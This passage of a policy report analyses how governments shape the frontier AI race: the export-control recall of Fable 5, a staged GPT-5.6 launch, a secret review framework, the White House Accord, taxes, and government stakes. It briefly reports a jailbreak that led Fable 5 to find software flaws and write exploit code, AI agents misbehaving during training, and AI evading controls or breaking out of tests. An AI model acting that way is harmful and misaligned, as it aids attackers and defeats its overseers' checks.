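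| 12 June | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The whole order, immediately | Anthropic and its customers | Rival suppliers, including makers of free models |
| Late June | Request to stage the release of GPT-5.6 | Nothing, formally | OpenAI and customers who had to wait | Customers approved for early access |
| 4 August | Framework for government reviews | Nothing, formally | Developers of leading closed models | Large companies that know the terms |
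| 29 September | White House Accord | Nothing | The six signatories | The signatories, which help to set the standards |

The first measure was President Trump's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of hacking ability.

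In Gan's model, a developer that accepts a month's delay alone loses about 2.75 percent of its expected value, compared with 0.25 percent if its rivals wait too. A developer therefore loses the most from a voluntary review when its rivals don't take part. These figures probably overstate the loss, because the developer can train its next model while the release is under review. For the same reason, such a review would slow the race less than a month's pause in research.

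### The recall of Fable 5

The order of 2 June explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls, to take a model off the market.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

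The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that some less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. If the findings are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used one of the other models.

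Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the conditions Anthropic agreed to were looking for its own security flaws, reporting malicious use and coordinating future launches with the government.

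The order applied to one company but worried others. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider how they would check users' nationality. Customers also learned that a government could switch off a model they depended on. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, reported that many more American businesses were talking about open-source models, which they can run on their own computers, and that the most capable of these were Chinese.

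Kahn thought the damage could not be undone. Anthropic's reported revenue in July suggests that most customers stayed, but they may have arranged a second supplier, which would make it easier for them to switch later. The order may therefore have unintentionally weakened the incentive to race slightly.

### Did other developers hold back in June?

OpenAI delayed a model, as would be expected if the order had frightened other developers. On 24 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials "approving access customer by customer". According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government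 had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

OpenAI announced the limited release two days later. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks and said it should not become permanent. The request had no legal force, but a company that had just seen its rival lose two models overnight would think carefully before refusing. The request also stopped OpenAI from taking full advantage of Fable 5's absence.

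The evidence about other companies is weak. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro slipped from its promised June launch to July, but gives no cause. In October, United Daily News reported that Google had shelved the model. Because the model never came out, the delay was more likely due to problems with the model itself than to Google waiting for political tension in Washington to ease.

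Anthropic went ahead with the launch of Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, the day the government lifted its controls, and Microsoft made a coding model generally available that week. But neither model was its developer's most powerful, so the companies had less reason to expect an order. Only OpenAI is known to have held back a model because of the government, which had asked it to.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

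The framework promised in June was ready by August 4, when officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from unnamed sources, such as those quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

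The framework reportedly covers closed models (those that customers can use only through a service) that are "state of the art" and pose a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said that neither condition was clearly defined. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. This makes the review more realistic but probably also more burdensome for developers, because a review of an earlier version could have run alongside their own tests.

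Under one reported term, the developer would keep the model in a secure environment during the review and limit its own employees' access. Developers use their best models to help build the next ones, so a month of limited access could slow research as well as releases. If every leading developer accepted this term, it would work a little like a shared limit on the speed of research. But the framework is voluntary, so a developer that skipped the review could keep using its model and pull ahead.

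Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Their makers disagree about whether this helps them. Avoiding review could help these developers catch up, but customers may prefer a model that the government has examined. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds because, as Kahn points out, users can strip the filters from an open-weight model, and nobody has found a way to make its trained safeguards resist a determined attacker. If developers could avoid a month's delay by releasing a model's weights, the framework would encourage the more dangerous kind of release.

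By September, groups from both left and right were asking the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read it. A smaller developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, and may discover late that it needs another month of work.

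### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised four layers of control: internal checks on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team to make sure those checks work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories set no penalties and no limit on speed. They acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

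Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably apply. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

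Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as it did before. This follows almost directly from Gan's model, in which developers choose how fast to go and the accord does not restrict that choice. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well audits work. An auditor who found that an AI system was evading its controls might persuade a board to stop training it. OpenAI twice halted some of its training that summer after its agents misbehaved, so bad news can slow a developer even without a speed limit. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audits, so a board that ignored a warning would face little outside pressure.

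The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. That could help a careful developer, since rivals that adopt the same standard can't undercut it on safety. But lawyers have pointed out that competitors who meet to set standards may face antitrust problems. Gan suggests that regulators should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices, without assuming that the first kind are harmless.

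### Case-by-case decisions and published rules

A developer that wants permission to release a model can spend money on making the model safer or on lobbying the officials who decide. Suppose that a refusal would cost it $500 million, and that it has $20 million to spend. Under a published test, better safeguards might cut the chance of refusal from 20 to 5 percent, an expected saving of $75 million. If officials instead decide each case by secret criteria, the same safeguards might cut the chance only to 15 percent, saving $25 million, while lobbying might cut it to 10 percent, saving $50 million, so the developer would do better to lobby.

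The Fable 5 episode partly supports this worry. Before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards, and testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours trying to break them. This did not prevent the recall, and the company says it received only verbal evidence for it. Kahn mentions an argument that Anthropic might have avoided the crisis with a different political communications strategy. When the crisis ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. That sounds much like licensing, which the June order did not authorise.

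But technical work also helped bring Fable 5 back. The government lifted its controls after Anthropic built a filter against the reported technique and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined it. According to DW, citing Reuters, the conditions in Lutnick's letter included detecting and fixing security problems.

Relations with officials may explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a polite request, since Anthropic was suing the government at the time and OpenAI had a Pentagon agreement. Timing may also explain the difference, because Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the jailbreak, while OpenAI had shown them its plans before launching GPT-5.6.

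Officials have reasons to keep some discretion. As with contracts, nobody can list every danger in advance, and developers can train their models to pass a known test. Publishing a test of hacking ability might also help attackers. These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to hide which models need a review, who decides and how a developer can appeal. Even the companies that know the August framework apparently can't tell what it means by "state of the art".

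Anthropic has proposed a scale to make such decisions more predictable. The draft would score a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first if weaker models really could do the same. Developers could use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first, and officials would have to explain why they had recalled a model over a low score. Anthropic is writing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Kahn noticed that OpenAI was not initially among them. A standard written by some competitors may not suit the rest.

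If reporting a jailbreak can get a competitor's model recalled for 19 days, developers have a strong incentive to look for flaws in each other's models. That scrutiny is useful, but the threat of a recall also gives developers a reason not to report flaws they find in their own models. A rule that gave developers time to fix flaws they reported themselves would remove much of that reason.

### Rules in Europe and the American states

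The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is closer to a published common rule. It applies to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice published in 2025 describes how they can comply.

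The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $65 billion, the maximum is $1.95 billion. That is a large fine, but it might not outweigh the reward for a hasty release. The company sells about $5.4 billion a month. If the required work would delay a release by a month and cost the company more than 36 percent of that amount, it would do better to skip the work and pay the fine. The Commission's power to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model is therefore probably the stronger threat.

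California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation; the European fine in the example above is nearly 2,000 times as large.

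California lets each developer write its own plan, then penalises it for breaking the plan. This makes developers' promises more believable, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. Illinois's audit law could make it harder for a developer to interpret its promises in its own favour. But an audit is most useful against a fixed standard, because a developer with a weak plan can pass by following it.

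The thresholds protect small companies from costs they can't afford. A $10 million audit would take 10 percent of the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales, but less than 0.02 percent for a company with $65 billion. The thresholds also exempt some competitors from the rules. That matters little while those competitors are far behind, but a threshold based on revenue could miss a new company that has a dangerous model and few customers.

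None of these laws limits how fast a developer may go, so Gan's offset applies to them too. They could still slow a race indirectly if developers had to delay releases to finish the required work. Because the laws bind all the largest developers in their market, such a delay would put each of them at less of a disadvantage than a company that delayed alone.

Developers nevertheless complain about having to satisfy several governments at once. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned of overlapping federal, state and international duties and considerable uncertainty about what they would require. On the day of Trump's June order, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal system. The plan would write recent and pending state laws into national law, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism" (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance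 of Frontier AI*, 2026). Members of Congress have also proposed federal laws, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight to a civilian body. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argued that such decisions should be made where the public can see and question them, not inside the national security agencies.

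## Taxes, revenue shares and government ownership

Rules on testing and release do not change the reward for winning the race. A government can also take part of that reward through a tax, a fee on sales or an ownership stake. Whether this slows the race depends mainly on whether the winner gives up a larger share than the other developers do.

### Taxing the prize or taxing everything

A tennis player with a sore knee must decide whether to play in a final. A 40 percent tax on all her income doesn't change the decision, because it takes the same share of the prize money and of the future earnings she would lose to a serious injury. A tax on prize money alone gives her a reason to rest.

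Gan's model works the same way. In the baseline, three businesses worth 1 each and a prize worth 3 give a prize share π of 0.50. If a government takes half of everything, each business is worth 0.5 and the prize 1.5, so the prize share is still 0.50. Nobody slows down, because the racing hurdle in Gan's formula stays at 8.3 percent a month.

If the government instead takes two thirds of the prize and nothing else, the prize falls from 3 to 1 and the prize share π falls to 0.25. Gan reports a case with that value of π, in which developers put 8.4 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 48.7 percent instead of 75 percent. Gan does not discuss taxes, so attributing the smaller prize to a tax is this report's interpretation. This report also calculated the hurdles below, using the same formula.

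| Tax | Each business after tax | Prize after tax | π | Racing hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 8.3% |
| Half of everything | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 8.3% |
| Two thirds of the prize alone | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.5% |
| Two thirds of a developer's value above 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 5.8% |
| Two thirds of a developer's value above 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.36 | 6.1% |
| Half of ordinary business, none of the prize | 0.5 | 3 | 0.67 | 10.8% |

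The tax in the bottom row makes the race worse. A country could create a similar tax by accident if developers paid tax on their ordinary sales but the winner could book its extra profit in a tax haven.

Taxing the prize raises 2 for the government, whereas lowering π by the same amount through equal payments to the three developers would cost it 6. If the government then divided the tax revenue equally among the developers, π would fall to 0.17 and the hurdle to 3.3 percent.

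An equal tax on everything is neutral only if developers would lose nothing but money in a catastrophe. Suppose the owners of each developer also value staying alive at 1, which no government can tax. The prize is then a third of everything at stake, and a 50 percent tax on profits lowers that share to a quarter. An ordinary profit tax would therefore slow owners who fear for their lives, though less than a tax on the prize would. It might also leave developers with less money for chips, an effect that Gan's model omits.

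### Why the prize is hard to tax

Company accounts don't show how much profit came from arriving first, so a government can't tax that profit directly. The nearest practical substitute is a higher tax rate on profits above some threshold. The table suggests that such a tax helps even if the threshold is too low or too high, though less than it would at the right level. The tax would also fall on a developer that grew large by making a better product. Part of the prize may be fame or political power, which the tax would not reach. If half of it were, a two-thirds tax on the other half would lower π only to 0.40.

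The developer most likely to win also has the most to gain from moving abroad. American companies have sometimes moved on paper by placing a foreign parent company above the American one, which tax lawyers call an inversion. A Senate bill that would tax AI companies' shares specifies when a foreign corporation counts as inverted, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. A tax based on where the customers are would be harder to escape, but a country could then tax only the part of the prize that its own customers pay for.

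A tax can slow developers only if they expect it while they are still choosing their speed. A tax passed after someone has won raises money but comes too late to slow the race. A tax announced in advance could even speed up the race. If it applied only to developers that reached some milestone after January 2030, a developer that got there in December 2029 would keep the whole prize. Developers may also doubt that a government would collect the tax, since the winner would be rich enough to lobby heavily against it.

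### Cheaper and dearer computing

Governments can also tax or subsidise what developers buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which a government influences the price of computing power:

1. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety.
2. Performance rises with the computing spent on it, raised to the power β. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance.
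3. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster rise with the computing it spends on safety, raised to the power α. But they fall as its performance rises, at a rate set by θ, which measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.
4. The winner gets 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, there is no prize and every developer bears a cost.

Written as a formula, with A for how productive safety work is, the odds of avoiding a disaster are:

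**A × (safety computing)<sup>α</sup> / (performance)<sup>θ</sup>**

Jensen and colleagues find that if developers are identical, dearer computing makes everyone safer when θ is greater than α/β, and less safe when θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that four times as much computing has twice the effect. A developer has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. Computing then becomes so cheap that it buys four times as much for both purposes:

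- If θ is 0.5, its odds improve to 12.7 to 1, or 93 percent.
- If θ is 1, nothing changes.
- If θ is 2, its odds worsen to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent.

A tax on chips would therefore help only if safety gets harder fast enough as models improve, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. The experiment looked at how models answer questions, so it is weak evidence about whether a much more capable model would try to break out of a test environment.

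A subsidy for one developer can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on its size. A moderate discount can raise the risk, for the same reason that cheaper computing for everyone can. If the discount is so large that rivals can no longer compete, the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing on safety, and the chance of a disaster approaches zero. This holds only if the developer cares about winning and not about having advanced AI sooner for its own sake. A government that offers one developer a modest discount in the hope of creating a safe leader might instead make a disaster more likely.

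Subsidising the more cautious developer does not reliably solve this. When a cautious developer gets cheaper computing, its reckless rival may cut safety further to keep up. If the reckless developer gets the discount instead, it is under less pressure, and the cautious one will not cut safety as much to catch up. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the cautious developer is reliably better only if its rival thinks safety is far easier than the cautious developer does and only the winner can cause a disaster. In other cases it may be safest to subsidise nobody.

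These results come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of values, so they are not proven to hold in general. They also concern discounts on computing for any purpose. A discount for safety research alone would be more useful, but the same chips can be used for other work, so the government would have to check how developers used them. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheap computing to developers who commit to a certain level of safety. They also summarise a 2021 study by Han and colleagues, which found that taxes on unsafe work and subsidies for safe work can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

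### Fees on chips for China

By December 2026 the US government had charged for chip exports and taken a stake in a chipmaker, but not in any frontier developer.

| Measure | Government's share | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's and AMD's sales of certain chips to China, August 2025 | 15% of revenue | Companies agreed |
| Stake in Intel, August 2025 | 9.9%, plus options to buy more | Done; a shareholder has sued |
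| Tariff on advanced AI chips, January 2026 | 25% of import value | Took effect |
| Sanders's bill on AI companies, June 2026 | 50% of shares | Introduced in the Senate |
| OpenAI's proposal, reported in July 2026 | 5% of each leading developer | Early talks |
| Stake in Nvidia, November 2026 | Not specified | Remarks by Trump |

In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

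The January rule on these exports does not appear to include the fee. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the announcement from the government's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, does not mention money. It lists three conditions for a licence: the sale must not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

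A separate proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), imposes the charge as a 25 percent tariff on certain chips entering the United States. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), chips made abroad would presumably be subject to this tariff before going on to China. The testing condition seems to ensure that they enter the country, and the proclamation rules out a refund when they leave. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips on import.

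Mint later put the government's share under the January licensing rule at around 15 to 20 percent of each sale, but the official rate is 25 percent of the import value. These figures could both be right if the import value is lower than the sale price. For example, if Nvidia declared a value of $8 billion for chips that it sold for $10 billion, the tariff would be $2 billion, or 20 percent of the sale price.

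The tariff has little effect on the race between American developers, because it exempts chips for American data centres, research and start-ups. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) says that broader tariffs might follow, along with a scheme to offset them for companies that manufacture in the United States. If those tariffs covered chips for data centres, they would raise the price of computing for American developers, and Jensen's question about θ would then apply.

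The money gives the government a reason to approve licences, and the same government decides whether the sales endanger security. If it allows sales with an import value of $10 billion, it earns $2.5 billion. If it refuses them, it earns nothing.

### The stake in Intel

Intel makes chips and is not a frontier developer, but its case shows how the US government can acquire shares in a company. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion for a 9.9 percent stake, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The money came from federal support that the government had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. By April 2026 the shares were worth $36 billion, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

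Intel described the government's holding as passive. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* reports that the government promised to support the existing directors in board elections. On paper, the deal gives the government a share of the profits but almost no say in the company.

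The way Intel came to agree suggests that the government had plenty of influence without formal rights. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes documents prepared for Intel's board and since unsealed by a court. A Commerce Department lawyer reportedly told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board was also advised to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. The documents give Intel's side of the conversation, and the full notes of the board's meetings remain sealed.

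An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the company's directors and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the deal on 5 March 2026, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026). He argues that the purchase was illegal and that the government extorted the shares. Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware state court to federal court in April.

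Intel is the largest of many such investments. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Earlier administrations also bought shares in companies, notably banks in 2008, but Congress had authorised those purchases. Tad DeHaven of Cato says the Trump administration has acted without such approval.

### Proposals for AI companies

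Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed that every leading American developer give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that the fund would be modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation it reached in March 2026. Trump said that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026).

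The news came days after the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which made the offer look like an attempt to win goodwill. The *FT* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to clear political obstacles by giving the administration a financial interest. But SiliconANGLE cites a report that OpenAI first raised the idea more than a year earlier, so the dispute over GPT-5.6 cannot have inspired it. It was unclear whether the other developers would also give up 5 percent.

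Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which he estimates would create a fund of roughly $7 trillion (The Next Web, 2026). An independent commission would manage the fund. The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* reports that the government would get votes and equal representation on each company's board, and could block decisions it considered harmful. In his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down.

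According to Quartz (2026), companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations so that the public owned half of those operations. Sanders also argued that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the government, would bear the loss. That is true only in the sense that the fund would have paid nothing for its shares. It would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

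Trump's idea of a government stake in Nvidia is the least developed proposal. In late November 2026 he told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company, though he had not raised the idea with Nvidia. Officials later said people should take the idea seriously. The Business Times notes that Nvidia, unlike Intel, has no comparable federal grants that the government could convert into shares.

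### Shares with votes and shares without

If the government owns the same fraction of every developer, its stake works like an equal tax on everything. It takes the same percentage of each business and of the prize, whether 5 or 50 percent, so π does not change. Neither Altman's fund nor Sanders's would slow Gan's developers merely by sharing in their profits.

The fund's interests would differ from those of each developer. When one developer overtakes another, the fund gains on one holding what it loses on the other, but in a catastrophe it would lose everything. It would therefore want every developer to wait another month if that cut the hazard by as little as 0.25 percent, the same threshold as under a common rule. But managers decide how fast a developer goes, so the fund's interests matter only to the extent that it can influence those managers.

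Gan's model can give a rough idea of how much influence the fund would need. Suppose managers treat each dollar of a rival's value as worth λ dollars of their own company's value. The racing hurdle then becomes:

**[Nr + κ(N−1)π(1−λ)] / [1 + λ(N−1)]**

If managers ignore their rivals, λ is 0 and this is Gan's formula. We can estimate λ by assuming that managers weigh owners' interests by their votes, and that a developer's private owners vote together and hold nothing in its rivals. If the fund has a 50 percent stake and half the votes in each developer, λ is 0.5, because an extra dollar of a developer's own value benefits both groups of its owners, while an extra dollar at a rival benefits only the fund.

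| Government's stake in each of three developers | λ | Racing hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, without votes | 0 | 8.3% |
| 5%, with 5% of the votes | 0.003 | 8.2% |
| 50%, with half the votes | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 100%, with all the votes | 1 | 0.25% |

Judging by the nearest cases Gan reports, a hurdle of 2.3 percent would lower the probability of catastrophe to between 12 and 33 percent. A 5 percent stake would make almost no difference, even with voting rights. Some investors already own shares in more than one developer, so real managers may start with a λ above 0.

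The calculation also assumes that the government votes like an investor who wants the whole industry to survive and prosper. An administration might instead want higher share prices before an election, or faster models for the military. With half the votes in every developer, it could speed up the whole industry as easily as slow it down.

### An owner that also buys and regulates

A government that owns part of a developer loses money when it regulates that developer strictly. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest when it decides whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The stake would be worth more than 200 times the maximum value of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, so the government would have much more at risk as an owner than as a customer.

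A delay at one developer would cost the government less if it also owned shares in that developer's rivals. In Gan's baseline, a developer that arrives a month late while its rivals arrive on time loses about 2.75 percent of its value, not counting the benefit of a lower hazard. If the government held 5 percent of OpenAI and nothing else, such a delay at OpenAI would cost it about $1.2 billion. If it held 5 percent of every developer, gains on the rivals' shares would offset most of that loss, leaving about $110 million. Altman's condition that every developer contribute would therefore reduce the conflict of interest considerably.

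Such a fund would not remove the government's conflict of interest. The government would still have a reason to protect the companies in the fund from those outside it, such as a start-up or a foreign maker of free models. It would also lose money on any rule that made the whole industry less profitable. If voters received a yearly dividend, as Alaskans do, they might oppose such a rule too.

DeHaven compares such a government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". Primack reports that Trump regularly boasts about the rise in Intel's share price, so he evidently treats it as a measure of success. CBS News reports that Trump personally holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. In November he helped get Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reinstated after the board removed him. The government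 owned no stake in Nvidia at the time, which shows that a president can influence a company's leadership without one.

Ownership could also distort purchasing. OpenAI's talks about a stake coincided with a White House order telling national security agencies to adopt commercial AI faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump administration reportedly in talks for U.S. government stake in OpenAI*. With a 5 percent stake, the government would get back at most five cents of every dollar it spent with OpenAI, which would give it little reason to buy. A contract's effect on the share price could matter more. If a large contract raised OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the government's stake would gain $426 million.

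The usual safeguard is to make the government's stake passive, as with Intel, but a government cannot use shares without votes to slow a race. An independent commission like the one in Sanders's bill could keep the president from controlling the votes, if he could not choose or dismiss its members at will. Democrats, who take control of Congress in 2027, have asked what prevents the existing stakes from influencing regulators, and DeHaven expects them to investigate.

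A government can also hold a veto without sharing in the profits. The U.S. government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it block certain company decisions. A similar share in each frontier developer, limited to decisions about dangerous models, would give officials no financial reason to approve a release. It would work much like a licensing system, and officials could use either one just as easily to favour a company they liked.

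## When governments are racing each other

A government that fears that a rival state will reach powerful AI first wants its own developers to move faster, and may buy, fund and regulate to speed them up. No higher authority can hold both the United States and China to a common rule.

### The game between two states

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a game to set out the usual case for racing. Two states each choose to hold back or to race, which means putting speed ahead of their other aims in AI. The table shows what one state gets from each combination of choices, and the game is the same for its rival.

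| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 4 | 2 |

A state that races earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each state therefore races regardless of what it expects the other to do. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back.

Now suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost each state 10, whoever caused it. There is a 20 percent chance of one if a single state races and a 30 percent chance if both do. Subtracting the expected loss gives a different game:

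| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | −2 |
| This state races | 2 | −1 |

Each state now does best by copying the other. If the chance of catastrophe with both racing were 50 percent instead of 30, a state that raced against a racing rival would get a payoff of −3, and it would hold back even if its rival raced. A state faces the danger from its rival's racing either way, so its choice depends on how much danger its own racing adds.

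In the 30 percent version, a state should race if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race. Two governments that both prefer not to race could therefore do so out of suspicion, and a speech about winning could be enough to start the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the original payoffs in three steps. First, they lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, to allow for catastrophe. This alone changes neither state's choice, because 1 is still better than 0. Second, they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, since winning may not bring as much power as advocates expect. Racing is still never the worse choice. Third, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because states that cooperate can make AI safer together. This makes holding back the best choice if the rival also holds back. Their conclusion depends on a high payoff for cooperation. They could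 have made a stronger case from danger alone, since their tables leave out the harm that a lone racer could do to both states.

### The case for racing, and its weak points

Advocates of racing fear that AI will give one state a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly found readers in Washington, argued that the survival of the free world would be at stake. In this view, an authoritarian government that gained such power might never lose it, and a democracy that held back would have no second chance. If AI systems began to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could soon become too large to close.

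Advocates can also argue that racing helps safety. Researchers learn more about controlling advanced AI when they can study it, and they may be able to use it as a research assistant. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a bigger lead can take more precautions, so a careful country might want to get well ahead and then slow down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would get so much power. Being slightly ahead may not be enough, and a large lead is hard to keep. They report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival could therefore steal the leading model. A rival that expected to be dominated might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centre.

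Racing also limits what safety research can achieve. Much of this research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and a bad result is useful only if the developer can then stop. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. And even a model that does exactly what its owners want could help them start a war.

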